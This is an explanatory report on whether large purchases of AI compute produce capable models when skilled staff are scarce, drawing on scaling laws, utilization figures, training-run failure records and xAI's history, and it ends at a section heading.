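# Whether large purchases of computing power produce capable AI when expertise is scarce

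## How computing power becomes AI capability, and where skill enters

Compute is the AI industry's word for the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Developers measure it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication, and training the largest models now takes more than 10²⁶ of them. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centers to supply compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the best-known AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

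A government or company with enough money can order chips, but it will find it harder to hire people who know how to turn them into a strong model. To predict which countries and companies will build capable AI, forecasters therefore have to judge how much a purchase of chips will produce when such people are scarce. That depends on what happens between the purchase and the finished model.

### Chips, training runs and scaling laws

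A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit AI, where most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, can do at most about 989 trillion operations per second, or close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at a numerical precision common in training. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses this figure in its efficiency calculations.

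A language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, chips process a huge body of text in short pieces called tokens, compare the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. It needs less compute than pre-training but much more human labor. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

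The compute in a pre-training run is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to the compute behind it. A common form is

L = E + a / C^b

where L is the error in predicting text, C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part of the error by the same proportion. This regularity explains much of the industry's appetite for chips, since a developer can run small experiments and predict what a far larger run will achieve.

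The prediction holds only for a fixed way of training, and even experts have recommended an inefficient one. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with growing compute budgets to put most of the increase into larger models and relatively little into more data. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They found that the rules perform about equally well at the small sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but that the newer rule is about 3.7 times as efficient at the compute levels of 2023. A team still following the 2020 advice at those levels would have wasted almost three quarters of its compute, and could have learned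 little about the problem from small experiments.

### From the purchase to the finished model

Chips first need a building with power and cooling, which electrical and construction engineers have to provide. Money does not always get that building ready quickly. Microsoft had plenty of AI expertise when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the risk of having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to Techzine's *Satya Nadella: Power shortage, not GPU inventory, is the problem*.

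Occupancy is the share of installed GPUs that have any job at all. It depends on cluster engineers, who have to keep thousands of machines running and schedule jobs without long gaps, and on having enough people with jobs worth running. Research leaves gaps even at the best developers. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* describes how GPU use in training comes in bursts, because researchers stop to study their results and decide what to try next.

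A GPU with a job can still spend most of its time waiting, for numbers to arrive from memory or for results from other chips. The standard measure of this loss is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU:

MFU = (tokens processed per second × FLOP needed per token) / (peak FLOP per second of all the chips)

Google researchers introduced model FLOPs utilization (MFU) in 2022 in the paper on their PaLM model. Its numerator counts only the arithmetic that training the model requires and excludes work that a chip repeats to save memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that the utilization reading on an engineer's dashboard can stay high while MFU drops if data transfer from memory is the bottleneck. A buyer who sees busy chips may therefore have a cluster that does little useful arithmetic.

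No developer gets near 100% model FLOPs utilization (MFU). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300 chips in steady operation, and 18% when the average includes the slow minutes after each restart. A researcher told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40%. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* includes an informal list of published figures from 2019 to 2025, which range from 30% to 55%. These figures are only roughly comparable because some developers report their best stretch and others report the whole run. Engineers raise MFU by dividing the model across chips so that few sit idle, writing code that moves less data, and recovering quickly from failures.

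A training run can reach 50% MFU and still produce a poor model if its data is poor. The capability gained from a given amount of compute depends on the training recipe: the model's design, its data, its settings and the later training stages. Researchers express the quality of a recipe as compute efficiency, and they multiply it by training compute to get effective compute. If a developer's recipe needs only a quarter of the compute that a baseline recipe needs to reach the same capability, then 10²⁵ FLOP of that developer's training compute equals 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

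Training recipes improve fast, but the exact rate is uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the estimates and guesses that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely disclose their training compute, benchmarks stop being useful within a few years, and the statistical models often assume that all developers have equally good recipes at any given time, which is plainly false.

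A large part of the improvement seems to come from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) tested this at small scale. Patel and Han took a publicly documented model recipe and a public training dataset for the years from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the results on fairly easy tests. Better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Beren Millidge had argued much the same from experience in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Data work means collecting text, removing duplicates and junk, choosing the mixture and, increasingly, generating artificial examples. It is less glamorous than designing new architectures, and a buyer can easily underrate it. However, Patel and Han tested only models that are tiny by current standards, and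 they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text.

The value of a recipe may also depend on how much compute is used with it. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. When they extrapolated trends like these to the compute levels of 2023, the move to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale). The extrapolation is long, from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 10²³. If it holds, an outdated recipe wastes a larger share of the compute in a large cluster than in a small one.

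Developers also have to work out how to train a model, and this research uses more computing power than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs for OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research and development compute in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Most of the spending therefore depends on research judgement, the scarce skill of knowing which experiments are worth running. This skill is also the hardest to assess from outside, because a cluster running pointless experiments looks the same as one running useful ones.

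### A worked example

Suppose two organisations each spend 90 days on one training run with 100,000 GPUs, but only one has an experienced team. Each GPU has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so in theory either cluster could do 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 seconds, or about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The figures below are illustrative. Uptime is the share of the 90 days in which the chips work on the run.

| | Experienced team | Inexperienced team |
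|---|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Uptime | 90% | 50% |
| MFU | 40% | 10% |
| Useful arithmetic | 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compute efficiency of the recipe | 1 | 0.1 |
| Effective compute | 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Poor engineering alone puts the inexperienced team behind by a factor of about seven. A recipe ten times worse increases that to about seventy. The experienced team could then match its rival's result with about 1,400 GPUs, while the inexperienced team would need some 7 million to close the gap with hardware.

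The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The experienced team would pass that mark, but the inexperienced one would fall short even before accounting for its recipe. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a speculative figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of 2026. If that is roughly right, neither team would be at the frontier today.

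An MFU of 10% is plausible, since The Information reported about 11% at xAI. The tenfold recipe gap is an assumption, and measuring the actual gaps between developers requires statistical comparison of many models. On Ho's central guess, a recipe ten times worse is one year out of date, and at the slow end of Ho's range it is a little over three years out of date. An inexperienced buyer can therefore fall behind very quickly, but can also recover much of the loss by copying what others published last year.

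### Sutton's argument and the reply to it

Much of the history of AI seems to count against the importance of skill. In the classic statement of this view, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit computation have beaten, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, methods based on how people understand the game lost to massive search in 1997, and the same happened in Go some twenty years later. Speech recognition moved from rules about words and the vocal tract to statistics, then to deep learning, and computer vision researchers abandoned hand-designed features.

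Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their compute were fixed. If it were, adding human insight would be one of the few ways to make progress, and it does help for a while. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly more time than a typical project lasts, a simple method with much more compute overtakes one built on human insight. The time spent adding that insight is then lost. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving indefinitely with more compute.

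This is encouraging for a buyer of chips, because the general methods are public and the hardware is scarce. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026), Ho examines whether a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute can make up the difference. It could try to invent better methods, but experiments need compute too, and the richest developers pay the highest salaries. It could copy its rivals' methods, but they can copy back, and each copied idea needs a new training run while the leaders move on. Or it could train on the outputs of stronger models (distillation), which Ho thinks may cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Ho concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. On this account, compute also attracts skill, because good researchers go where the pay and the chips are.

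The opposing claim is that hardware yields little without expertise, and its best support is that model research makes larger training runs possible. Patel and Han warn against reading their 3.7-fold figure as the whole value of better model recipes. As models and clusters grow, training breaks because the adjustments to the parameters explode or vanish, memory runs out, or the run becomes too slow to finish. Much of model research has consisted of pushing back these limits, and without it the extra compute would have been unusable. An efficiency factor doesn't capture this contribution, because no large run has succeeded with the old methods to provide a comparison.

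Many good ideas have also needed little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each. About half would have been possible on no more than eight H100s, which suggests that people were often scarcer than chips. But the estimates cover only published experiments and leave out failures, and the compute required has been growing about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount.

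The two positions conflict less than they appear to. In Sutton's examples, experts in chess or phonemes lost to experts in search, statistics and computing hardware, and the 1997 chess program ran on hardware and software built for the purpose. Sutton shows that knowledge of the subject matter is a poor substitute for compute, but leaves open whether an organisation can do without people who know how to use compute. Ho's comparison has a similar limit because DeepSeek, MiniMax and their American rivals all know how to train a model. It shows how much a tenfold advantage in chips matters among competent teams. Neither argument settles whether a ministry could produce capable AI by buying 50,000 GPUs if its staff were a dozen people who had never trained a large model.

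### How easily compute replaces skill

Economists have a number for this kind of question. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Take a production function with two inputs, compute K and skilled labor L, in equal weight:

Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, like ovens and bakers, and the scarcer input limits output. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

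When K = 1 and L = 1, output is 1 in every case. Compute then rises a hundredfold while skill stays the same.

| Elasticity | r | Output with K = 100, L = 1 | Output with K = 100, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0 (limit) | 10 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times the compute roughly doubles output, and most of that gain arrives with the first tenfold increase. Adding still more compute would never raise output above twice its starting level. With an elasticity of 2, the same purchase multiplies output by about 30. The last column shows the effect of then doubling the skilled staff, which nearly doubles output when the elasticity is 0.5 but adds only about 8% when it is 2. A buyer in the first situation would do better to recruit skilled staff than to order more chips.

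Sutton's history suggests a high elasticity, at least over decades, while the claim that hardware is useless without experts implies a low one. The worked example assumes an elasticity of 1, since it multiplies each team's chips by its efficiency, so that having seventy times as many chips exactly offsets the lack of skill. This may overstate what the inexperienced team can do. If adding machines causes failures faster than its engineers can fix them, more chips will not make the run succeed.

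In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied this kind of formula to AI research, with research compute and human researchers as the inputs. They produced two estimates of the elasticity of substitution, one above 1 and one below, and gave a plausible reason for each. It could be above 1 because careful researchers can design better experiments and so need fewer of them, which makes labor a substitute for compute. It could be below 1 because ideas eventually need testing at scale, and skill cannot replace the compute this requires. Whitfill and Wu were studying what happens when labor becomes abundant and compute does not. A buyer with idle GPUs has the opposite shortage, but the same elasticity determines how well one input can make up for a lack of the other.

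In the formula, a buyer that hires a foreign team, downloads an open-weight model or follows a published recipe is acquiring more L rather than replacing skill with compute. Whether a country can do that quickly depends on labor markets, visas, export rules and what leading developers choose to publish. A low elasticity would make acquiring L more urgent.

### Measuring the result

The formula's output is abstract, so comparing real models requires a test. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from an independent company that evaluates AI models, combines several tests into one score. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science, and a general category covering factual knowledge and reasoning. One coding test has 132 tasks in real software projects, each graded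 on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change.

Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of its index with version 5 on October 27, 2026. It dropped three tests, added two and upgraded three more, and 60% of the score now comes from tests whose questions or answers are private, which makes it harder to train a model toward them (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version at its launch with 58. The top score was lower because the test was harder; in August, according to Artificial Analysis, the older Claude Opus 5 had led version 4.1 with 63. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported a similar drop with the previous big revision in January, when top scores went from 73 to 50 or below.

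The gaps between models also change between versions. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5, though it had not become worse. Some open-weight models may have scored higher earlier partly because of practice on public tests, or the new tests may demand more of what they lack. We can't tell these explanations apart from the change of version alone, so comparisons between developers, or between a developer's position before and after some event, must use a single version.

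Compute used during testing also affects the score. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, for about ten times the cost per task, so two scores are comparable only if the models used similar effort. The index also mostly tests English text. Artificial Analysis measures Hindi, Arabic and other languages separately, so a national project could succeed in building a good model for one of those languages without its index score showing it.

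## What engineers had to do in large training runs

Several developers have published detailed records of training their models, which show what skilled staff contribute to a cluster. The nearest thing to a controlled test comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which trained two language models with about the same amount of compute. The later model was much better.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

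In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher (5.76 × 10²³ FLOP). Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also took less computing power to run, because it was a quarter of the size.

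To choose that size, the team trained more than 400 smaller models. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets, the largest 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. A model too large for its budget is trained on too little text, and one that is too small cannot make full use of its training text. At each budget, error therefore fell as model size increased, then rose again, and the best size was the one with the lowest error. The team extended the trend in best size to Gopher's budget, almost 200 times the largest in that set. This method and two others gave estimates of 40 to 70 billion parameters.

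Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten) and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. In 2020, Kaplan's team at OpenAI had advised 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the text. Part of the error in that advice came from the team's learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and developers lower it as a run nears its end. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on little data look less effective than it was. Developers trained most of the largest models of the period, which had up to 530 billion parameters, on only about 300 billion tokens.

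Not all of the 7.6 points can be attributed to the allocation rule, because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter updates), a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens and a different mix of data. DeepMind also had only two large runs to compare. But it had predicted the result from small experiments, so the other changes probably don't explain most of it.

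Buyers no longer need expertise or experiments to choose a model's size, because a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter has been published. Training compute in FLOP (C) is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so the rule gives N ≈ √(C/120). For 10²⁴ FLOP, that is about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens.

Experienced teams run their own scaling experiments as well as consulting the published rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Meta's engineers did this on their own data before training their largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). From the results, they estimated that the best use of their 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP budget was a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. The rule of thumb would have given them about 560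 billion parameters. That might not have hurt performance much, because they also found that the balance between model size and training data matters less as compute grows.

Developers also have good reasons to break the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest training error on a fixed training budget. A developer that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because each answer costs less. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters that was trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 3,700 per parameter.

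### Hardware failures and checkpoints

Meta trained OPT-175B, its open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3, shortly before DeepMind published its rule for matching model size to training data. By that rule, the model was far too large. Its training schedule covered 300 billion tokens, but Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained on 3.7 trillion. Meta released the engineers' logbook, which is still one of the fullest accounts of what goes wrong in a large run.

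At each step of a training run, every GPU processes its share of the text, the GPUs combine their results, and none can go on until the others have finished, so one broken chip can stop thousands. To limit how much work is lost, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and the optimizer's state from which training can resume. After a failure, engineers or their software have to notice that the job has stopped, find the faulty machine, replace it, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps done since it was saved.

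*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures on 992 GPUs led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines and removed the faulty ones. They replaced more than 100 machines in all, and the paper estimates from this that the software restarted the run automatically at least 70 more times.

Two years later Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, over sixteen times as many. In 54 days the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them unexpectedly, or about once every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected stops, and faulty GPU memory caused another 72. Engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, and the run spent more than 90% of the period on useful training.

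Losing less than 10% of the time to 466 interruptions means that each took under 17 minutes on average, including repeated training steps. If each had taken two hours and the machines had failed just as often while running, the same cluster would have trained for only about 56% of the time. Meta's engineers avoided this by shortening start-up and checkpointing and by building tools that record traffic between GPUs, so they could find stalled machines. They also looked for GPUs that still worked but ran slowly, since one of these can slow down thousands of others.

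The counts for OPT and Llama 3 aren't strictly comparable, because a manual restart need not involve "significant" work. Still, Meta, which trained both models, went from frequent manual restarts to almost complete automation while its cluster grew more than sixteenfold. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has reached a similar standard. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a ByteDance system that kept 9,600 GPUs training 97% of the time over three months, despite 38,236 explicit failures.

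Experience with a small cluster doesn't prepare engineers well for large training runs, which fail more often. *TrainMover* (2024) reports that a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, compared with 2.7 hours for Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. A team can restart the smaller job by hand a few times a day, but it needs automation from the start for the larger one.

Engineers also had to keep the GPUs busy between failures. Llama 3's training reached a model FLOPs utilization of 43% on 8,192 GPUs. This fell to 41% on 16,384 GPUs because each group of GPUs had less text to work on per step. In a later stage, with much longer documents, utilization was 38%, still more than three times the figure reported for xAI. The engineers split the model across chips in four ways at once and kept the splits that need the most communication inside a single server, where the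 links are fastest.

Engineers can easily get such a layout wrong. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes problems in training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. When the team went from 16 machines to 60, throughput in tokens per second fell by 22% until engineers changed how they divided the model. At one point the job took more than eight hours to start loading data.

### Loss spikes

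In a healthy run, the loss, which measures the model's error on each batch of text, falls gradually. In a loss spike, it jumps. An update overshoots, the model predicts badly, and the next updates may overshoot too. Many spikes fade within a few steps. In others, the loss stays high, and engineers have to go back to a checkpoint from before the jump.

The OPT team had to learn which checkpoints to restart training from. They noticed that the loss tended to rise out of control when the signals in the model's last layer grew sharply and a scaling factor that keeps very small numbers from rounding to zero collapsed. They therefore restarted from checkpoints where the scaling factor was still high enough and after which the signals shrank, and they lowered the learning rate. They also tried a simpler optimizer, but progress stalled and they switched back.

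*COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM team encountered about 20 loss spikes and got past them by going back about 100 steps and skipping the batch that had triggered each one. Bad data is sometimes the cause. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to sequences such as a single token repeated from beginning to end. But PaLM's engineers found that the same batches caused no spike when they started from a different checkpoint, and *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that skipping the offending batch only delays the next failure by a few steps.

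The best recent evidence comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), which the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi published with its full training logs. The team trained two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on identical batches in the same order. The smaller model had 509 spikes and the larger one had 105, so the data can't be the only cause.

The team's largest model, with 375 billion parameters, was even harder to train. A monitoring program checked the loss every 30 minutes and resumed from a recent checkpoint after a bad jump. In 40 cases the run had to go back further. Near step 199,555 the loss rose from about 0.9 to 18, and when training resumed from step 199,500, it kept spiking in nearly the same place. Going back to step 196,000 fixed this, but new spikes appeared a little later. The program had no limit on how often it could retry the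 same checkpoint, and the run resumed from one checkpoint more than forty times before it got past the spikes.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of similar size that had no spikes in its final run. The model sends each token to 4 of 256 sub-networks, called experts, and in early runs this routing became unstable. The standard remedy corrects each expert's share of the tokens by a fixed amount, and the team suspected that it kept overshooting when the shares were almost even. They replaced it with corrections that shrink as the shares become more even, and made other changes.

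Nobody can fully explain why one of these runs was smooth and the other was not. The K2 Team suspects the cause was its decision to keep the learning rate high throughout, and Hugging Face admits that the field doesn't fully understand such instabilities. Experienced engineers are better at coping with loss spikes, but they too lack a complete theory of them.

### Errors that the loss does not reveal

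Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, trained SmolLM3 on 384 GPUs for almost a month. Its engineers had already trained several models and tested this one at small scale, but throughput collapsed within hours of launch. The 24-terabyte dataset had overfilled a shared storage system, which was removing files that the run still needed. The engineers copied the data to every machine and kept a spare machine loaded with it, so that they could replace a failed machine without spending an hour and a half copying data.

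Throughput still kept dropping. The engineers could reproduce the drops on any single machine they chose, which ruled out a hardware fault. When they shortened the planned run, the drops became smaller. The cause was the data-loading program, which built an index in memory that grew with the number of planned steps, so short tests had never exposed the problem. The replacement program made the loss noisier because it failed to shuffle text within a batch, a bug that someone remembered from years before.

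The most expensive error produced no warning, and the loss fell smoothly for two days. But after about a trillion tokens, the model was scoring worse than SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 was older and had little more than half as many parameters. The engineers suspected the code that splits the model across GPUs, because it was one of the few parts they had not tested separately. That code had given every GPU in a group the same random seed, so supposedly independent parts of the model started out correlated. The engineers fixed the bug within a day of noticing the low scores, then restarted from zero, discarding about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens of training.

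A team without SmolLM2's saved checkpoints would probably have finished the run with a working model, roughly as good as the older one at almost twice the cost, and had no obvious reason to suspect a problem. The compute-efficiency figure in the worked example represents this kind of loss.

Even the leading developers run into silent errors. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a rare bug in a routine function for adding numbers corrupted results during GPT-4.5's training without stopping the job, and OpenAI's engineers spent a long time tracking it down.

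### Published and tacit know-how

Tacit know-how is skill that people gain by practice and have not written down, because they can't or have no reason to. Published know-how is available to anyone who can read the paper or run the code. Each of the tasks above involves both.

| Task | In papers, courses or open software | Mostly learned on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing compute between parameters and data | The Chinchilla rule and the experiments behind it | When to depart from the rule |
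| Surviving hardware failures | Checkpointing, automatic restarts, spare machines | Running newly released chips, finding slow or silent faults |
| Handling loss spikes | Monitoring programs, more stable model designs | Choosing a restart point, deciding when to change the settings |
| Catching hidden bugs | Test procedures, public checkpoints for comparison | Knowing what to suspect |

More of the expertise needed for large training runs is being published. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) covered parallelism, checkpointing and automatic restarts in about an hour and a half at a summer school organized by Argonne National Laboratory. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints from its six models, along with the data and code, so a newcomer can now make the comparison that saved SmolLM3 without having trained an earlier model. Developers also copy whole designs. For example,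 Kimi K2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, started from the architecture of DeepSeek-V3.

Hugging Face argues that much of the skill still comes from practice. It calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and says that teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than teams that train one a year. The shuffling bug supports this, because an engineer recognised it from an earlier run. But the playbook now describes the bug, so the next team can read about it. Know-how often stays tacit only until someone describes it, so the important questions for a buyer are how long that takes and how much stays tacit.

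### How quickly newcomers have caught up

Hugging Face wrote in October 2025 that two or three people with enough compute could probably handle the main pre-training work for a model like Llama 3, which Meta had described only 15 months earlier. This is an informed but untested opinion. Hugging Face trained its own SmolLM3 on 384 GPUs, and running a 16,000-GPU cluster like Meta's involves a good deal more than the main pre-training work.

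Pluralis reports that one researcher reproduced the core stages of post-training on a single machine within weeks, mainly by following the SmolLM3 recipe. This is evidence that the basic procedure is not a secret of the leading laboratories. Matching those laboratories' results is harder, and also depends on private data and a great deal of experimentation.

Trinity Large is the strongest case of a smaller group training a big model. Arcee, which makes the model, shared the work with Prime Intellect, which managed the cluster, and DatologyAI, which prepared the data. They relied on open training software and published designs, and trained on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. The chips were so new that some versions of the standard software didn't fully support them, so the engineers tried successive versions to find one that worked well. New firmware gradually reduced the GPU faults.

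These teams had prior experience, though. The team reused a dataset from an earlier model and trained two smaller versions first. The K2 Team had also trained a large model before, and Hugging Face's experience goes back to BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters from 2022. These cases show that people with some experience can get far using published know-how without belonging to a leading laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence of what a ministry with a dozen novices could do.

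The sample is also biased, since teams rarely write a long technical report about a model that failed. According to Hugging Face, someone often gets 100 GPUs for three months, picks a model size arbitrarily and trains on whatever data is available, and six months later nobody uses the result. Imbue, an AI company that set up its own cluster for a model with 70 billion parameters, at first couldn't install software because the machines' clocks were wrong enough to fail security checks. A new team can expect many problems like this, though they are easy to solve.

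Scale is another limit. Trinity Large and K2-Horizon have about as many parameters as the largest Llama 3 model, but they use only a small fraction of them for each token. Training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens, so theirs is much lower than their size suggests.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Pre-training tokens | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
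| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| K2-Horizon, largest model (2026) | 24 billion | 15 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3, largest model (2024) | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Meta used about 18 times as much compute in 2024 as the K2 Team used for its largest model two years later. A leading model of 2026 is speculatively estimated to use about 600 times as much as the K2 Team's. Newcomers have trained sound models with around 10²⁴ FLOP, but there is no comparable public record of a newcomer succeeding at the frontier, where training runs fail in new ways and only a handful of companies employ engineers who have seen those failures.

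Those companies also turn experience into tools. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 after building GPT-4.5 with far fewer people than the original had needed. By then, much of what its engineers had learned was built into OpenAI's internal software, which other companies can't get by buying chips.

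## xAI: a very large cluster and the loss of its research team

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had both a very large cluster and a skilled team in 2025. Over the following year it lost most of the team but kept adding chips, so its record is a rough test of how much each contributed. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. xAI's language models are all versions of Grok.

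### Fast entry, 2023 to 2025

Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders, most of them from leading laboratories. Igor Babuschkin, Manuel Kroiss, Toby Pohlen and Guodong Zhang came from DeepMind, and Christian Szegedy, Tony Wu and Zihang Dai from Google. Greg Yang had worked at Microsoft, Kyle Kosic at OpenAI, Ross Nordeen at Tesla, and Jimmy Ba at the University of Toronto.

Some of them had invented methods that the whole field uses. Ba co-wrote the paper that introduced Adam, which was for years the standard optimizer for language models. Szegedy co-invented batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range. Yang had worked out how to tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reuse them on a large one, which avoids expensive experiments. xAI therefore had tacit know-how before it had many chips.

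In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It named the cluster Colossus and later more than doubled it. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes similarly fast work on a second cluster. xAI bought a nearby warehouse in March 2025, and by late August it had enough cooling there for about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. A comparable project had taken Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. xAI also bought a disused power plant across the state border in Mississippi and rented gas turbines, and Mississippi regulators let it run the turbines for up to a year without a permit.

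xAI's models improved about as fast as it built its data centers. Grok 3 passed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute in February 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Grok 4 briefly led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index after its July release. In September, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still placed xAI "squarely in the frontier-AI race".

xAI reached the frontier in about two years as a new company. This is good evidence that a rich buyer can enter quickly, but much weaker evidence that chips are enough, because Musk hired the experts first, when a famous founder with a large budget could still persuade a dozen of them to leave their jobs. A buyer who can't recruit such a team has little reason to expect the same result from the same cluster.

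### The founders leave

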